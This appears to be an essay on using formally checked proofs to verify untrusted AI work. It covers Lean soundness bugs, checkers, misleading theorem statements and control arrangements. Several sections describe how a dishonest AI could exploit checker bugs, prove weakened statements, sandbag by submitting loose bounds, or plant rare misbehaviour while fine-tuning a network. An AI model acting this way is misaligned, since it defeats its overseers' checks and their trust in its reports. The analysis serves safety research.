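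skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes an account of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer. Users of Lean can define new types of object, and a type can have a parameter that none of its parts use. When the kernel processed certain definitions that nest one type inside another, it dropped these parameters without checking them. An author could put a malformed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel, but a file can contain code that sends a definition to the kernel directly.

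The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda did check the dropped parameter, but an unrelated bug let through an expression that Kumar's proof used. The current version of nanoda already had a fix. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass, but that users have to keep both checkers up to date.

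Multiplying two checkers' error rates can overstate the protection they give together. If each accepts one invalid proof in a million and their errors are independent, both will accept a randomly chosen invalid proof one time in a trillion. That figure doesn't apply to a dishonest author, who would search for a proof that both accept. The errors also may not be independent, because separate checkers can share code or ideas. Slides by Lean (2026) list four kernels in three programming languages, but one of them, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the original.

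The bug was one of several that summer. The Lean (2026) release notes for July 22 describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean (2026) notes for August 10 list fixes for five soundness bugs, including these two, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five also affected comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker.

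A checker can also mislead its users when its kernel is not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few lines of nonsense as a correct proof of the theorem because of a bug in a low-level function for extracting part of a string. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

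According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knowingly used the bug to publicize his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker. No AI system cheated on its own initiative in this case. Anyone who reviewed his proof could see the cheat in it, and so could Claude. The post also contains a disputed prediction that within a year, a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.

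The combination of capable models and training should worry us. Trail of Bits also found its bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A system that can write compact proofs about large networks would presumably be good at finding such bugs, and training it to get proofs accepted would reward it for using them. Ordinary users seldom hit one by accident, but that rarity offers little protection against an optimizer that makes millions of attempts.

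Compact proofs need few of Lean's features, so a checker for them could accept only a few simple kinds of definition. That restriction would have excluded the nested types in Kumar's proof. Checking the run of C requires an even simpler program, which only adds, multiplies and compares exact fractions and can be short enough for one person to read.

The need for faster proof checking conflicts with keeping the kernel small. Gross told Filan that checking time often grows faster than the size of the program being verified, and that one example in his doctoral thesis would have taken over 4,000 millennia. He blames the proof assistants more than the problems, and estimates that Coq has had between zero and two engineers working on performance in its roughly 40 years. Proof assistants could probably be made much faster, but any optimization inside the kernel adds code that has to be correct.

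### Statements that miss the point

A sound checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem as an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. Rute (2025) mentions an even simpler trick, which is to put inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. For example, "if n is greater than 5 and less than 3, this network is 100% accurate" is true of any network, because no such n exists. Rute thought that AI systems had rarely exploited such quirks so far, but could do so more often.

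People can fix this by writing the statement in a separate file that the AI system can't change, and using a tool such as comparator to confirm that the proof is of that statement. This can save a lot of reading. OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can check the translation into Lean by reading 12 statements instead of 249 pages. The reader would also have to read any new definitions that the statements use.

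But people can also write a statement that leaves out something they care about. Lean reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved the result correct. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. In this case the AI's code also had to pass zlib's test suite, so the theorem wasn't the only constraint on it.

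kirancodes, in *Who watches the watchers*, set a Claude agent to look for bugs in the Lean version by running it on generated inputs. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that the proofs assume works correctly.

Benchmarks on open problems have the same difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdos*, people state each conjecture in Lean, and a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. If the Lean translation omits a condition, a model might refute it with a trivial counterexample and leave the original question open.

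People can specify the statement to be proved more easily for compact proofs than for most software, because it always has the form "the network's average score on the distribution D is at least b". They could write and review this form once in Lean, then fill in the weights, D and the scoring function f for each network. The AI system would supply only b and the proof. It should not also choose D, because it could then leave out the inputs on which the network fails. Choosing D and f well is still hard, for the same reasons that it is hard to say which theorems would be worth proving, but people do not have to delegate that choice to the AI system.

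### What a proof from an untrusted author is worth

If the checker is sound and people have specified the theorem, the bound is true regardless of why the AI wrote the proof. A short proof of a tight bound is hard to write without using a real regularity in the network, so achieving both also suggests that the proof contains something worth learning.

OpenAI's October 2026 release illustrates how much machine checking matters when an AI system produces mathematics in bulk. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts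 because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says that results without a Lean version may contain errors, so a mathematician relying on one has to check the argument herself or trust someone who has.

But the Lean versions don't help people understand the results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI thinks people still need to understand and collectively verify arguments that machines produce, and wants funding for this work. Benchmarks mostly don't measure whether a proof helps people do this. Lean runs a public benchmark for hard formalization problems that accepts any correct proof, whether or not people can read it.

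An unreadable proof can still provide a guarantee, but Gross's argument for proving weak theorems depends on people learning from the proof which mechanisms matter. If an AI system has to explain the proof, people must trust its explanation, which the checker can't verify. Gross suggests separating the part of the proof about the idealized network from the part that matches it to the real one, which could reduce the need for that trust. The idealized network is then a checked part of the proof, and if it is small enough, people can study and test it themselves instead of relying on the AI system's description.

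A dishonest AI system can also mislead people by holding back effort. A sound checker will reject a false bound, but the system can submit a loose one, and nobody can easily tell whether it did its best. If developers deployed whichever of two models had the better bound, the system could favor one by putting less effort into the other's proof. Competing proofs from several independent systems would make this harder, since anyone can check which bound is best.

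### How narrow the author can be

Premise 4 rests on the hope that an AI system skilled only at formal proofs could produce the proofs needed. Such a system would be less dangerous than a general one because it would lack the skills to do much harm.

A 2024 result gave some reason to expect specialized systems to lead. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. People translated the other problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof searched for proofs that Lean would accept. Gross told Filan that he thinks AlphaProof used Lean because AI models were not yet good enough at catching mistakes in informal proofs to grade them during training.

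General models caught up within a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes an experimental OpenAI model that scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or tools, and three former medalists graded them. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad.

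General models have also learned to write formal proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as its "project manager". By 2026, when it proved Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude was working largely on its own for days. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of its next major model found the ten results of August 2026 and then formalized them. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that a single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of the results in the October release.

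Dedicated provers are still competitive on some tasks. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover is first on the leaderboard run by Lean, with 264 problems solved. The leaderboard's organizer usually left out problems that another prover, Aristotle, could solve in a single query, so it is not a neutral comparison of all systems.

These examples show that general models can write formal proofs, but they don't rule out that specialized models can too. For compact proofs, it matters more how well a prover handles unfamiliar definitions. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriSoftBench* that most benchmarks for AI provers come from mathematics built on Lean's standard library, while proofs about software depend on many definitions specific to one project. They collected 500 proof tasks from real software projects to test provers on such definitions. Compact proofs are more like software proofs in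 this way, because each kind of network needs its own definitions of the layers, the relaxed inputs and the boundary cases. A good record on Olympiad problems may therefore tell us little about how well a prover would handle compact proofs.

Gross expected the formal part to be largely an engineering problem. In early 2025, he thought models could already give a basically correct outline of why a program works, but still had difficulty turning it into a full proof. There was less training data for proof assistants than for Python, and a small error invalidates a proof, whereas a classifier can be slightly wrong about the tone of a review and still be useful. He was hopeful because proof assistants return detailed error messages, which a model can use to repair its attempts.

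This suggests that a general system could work out how the network functions and a narrow one could turn its findings into a formal proof. But premise 4 would then be true only of the narrow system. If Gross is right that finding short proofs is "understanding-complete", the difficult part is understanding the network, and a system that can do that for a language model would be a very capable AI researcher. It would probably also know how to improve such models, even if it were asked only to explain them.

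A system with checkable output is therefore not necessarily a narrow system. An accountant who steals from his clients may still file correct tax returns, and checking them would not reveal the theft. Similarly, a general model that would cause harm if it had the chance can write a valid proof. Checking the proof establishes that the theorem is true but does not make the model any less dangerous.

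### Effects that bypass the proof

Premise 5 would make the intentions of the proof's author less important, because even a dangerous system can't do much if it can only hand over a proof. The premise is roughly right for a system that only proves Q, but it becomes harder to defend as the system takes on more of the tasks.

One problem is that Lean proof files can contain code that runs while Lean processes them. Proof authors use such code to automate tedious steps, but according to the Lean project, malicious code running in the same process as the kernel has crude ways to get a bad proof accepted. It might also affect the computer it runs on. It would be safer for one isolated machine to process the file and export the finished proof as plain data, and for another machine to check only that data.

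Searching for the mechanism involves many more actions than submitting a proof. An AI system that runs experiments on a language model needs access to the model's weights, a large amount of computing power and permission to execute its own code. People can restrict all of these, for instance by isolating the system and having separate software control its resources. But the protection then comes from the restrictions, as it would for an AI system doing any other research, and requiring the final output to be a proof adds little protection.

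A less obvious problem arises if the system can change the network it is studying. Gross's most promising route to proofs about large models is to fine-tune them until their small errors shrink, and developers would then deploy the fine-tuned version. An AI system in charge of the fine-tuning could affect the world through that network as well as through the proof, for example by training the network to misbehave on one input in a million. A proof that the network is right at least 95% of the time can be valid, short and tight without ruling this out. To avoid the problem, people could run the fine-tuning themselves with a fixed program, or require a theorem that covers every input.

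If people ask the system what its proof means, it can also influence them through its explanation. They could limit this by allowing only answers that they can test against the network, but that would rule out much of what makes an explanation helpful.

So the argument best supports an arrangement in which people choose the theorem, fixed programs or trusted researchers look for the mechanism, and an isolated AI system writes only the formal proof. It gives much less support for having a general AI system do the whole project.

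### Where Gross and Agrawal went next

At the end of the interview, Gross told Filan that he and Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the Max-of-K paper, were founding a start-up, which they named Theorem, to scale up software verification with AI. Gross said they wanted to close the gap between a model's correct informal reasoning and a formal proof. They were not trying to improve AI models' reasoning, which he said "wouldn't necessarily be good for safety anyway".

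Gross proposed, as one early project, translating proofs from one proof assistant to another, since the original proof shows that the reasoning is right. The company, Theorem, later reported a similar project in which AI models translated all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. The work took about two person-days, compared with the company's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand.

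Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a program that reads the Rocq source and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, so neither a model nor a human reviewer has to write the 1,276 correctness statements. Models then write the translation and the proof, and the program grades both. This works because the original source already determines what a correct translation is. Compact proofs have a similar advantage, since a network's weights and the brute-force calculation define its accuracy exactly.

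Proofs of this kind are long. In an online discussion of the translation, Gross and Spitters (2026) say it is about 60,000 lines of Lean, and that proving it equivalent to the original took about 720,000 lines of Rocq, or 12 lines of proof per line of code. Gross had told Filan to expect 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, which would mean at least 300 million lines of proof for the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system. He argued that this length matters much less if people no longer have to write the proofs.

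Theorem raised $6 million in January 2026, according to AngelBacked's *Theorem*. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that the company had four employees and was working with customers in AI research labs and chip design. One customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old, unreliable program. Theorem's system generated 16,000 lines of new code, which the customer deployed without reading. People could instead review a specification of a few hundred lines, and automated checks compared the new program with that specification.

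The company's "fractional proofs" combine analysis of a program with tests on generated inputs, so they are not proofs in the strict sense. The company claims that with this method, the amount of testing needed to find a bug grows with the logarithm of the bug's rarity. If so, finding a bug that affects one input in a billion would take only about 1.5 times as much testing as finding one that affects one in a million, rather than 1,000 times as much. Such a method can find bugs efficiently without guaranteeing that none are left.

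All of these projects concern ordinary software. They use a trusted check to verify the work of an untrusted AI, as an AI-written compact proof would require. But in these projects a person or an existing program has already determined what the code should do, and nobody has to discover how a network works first.

Max-of-K would be a natural first test of whether an AI system can do that as well. The theorem already exists, and the handmade proofs provide a baseline for length and tightness. The system would receive a network's weights and return only a certificate computation and a formal proof of its soundness. A current model may have been trained on the published proofs, so a fairer test would use a task of similar size that nobody has explained yet.
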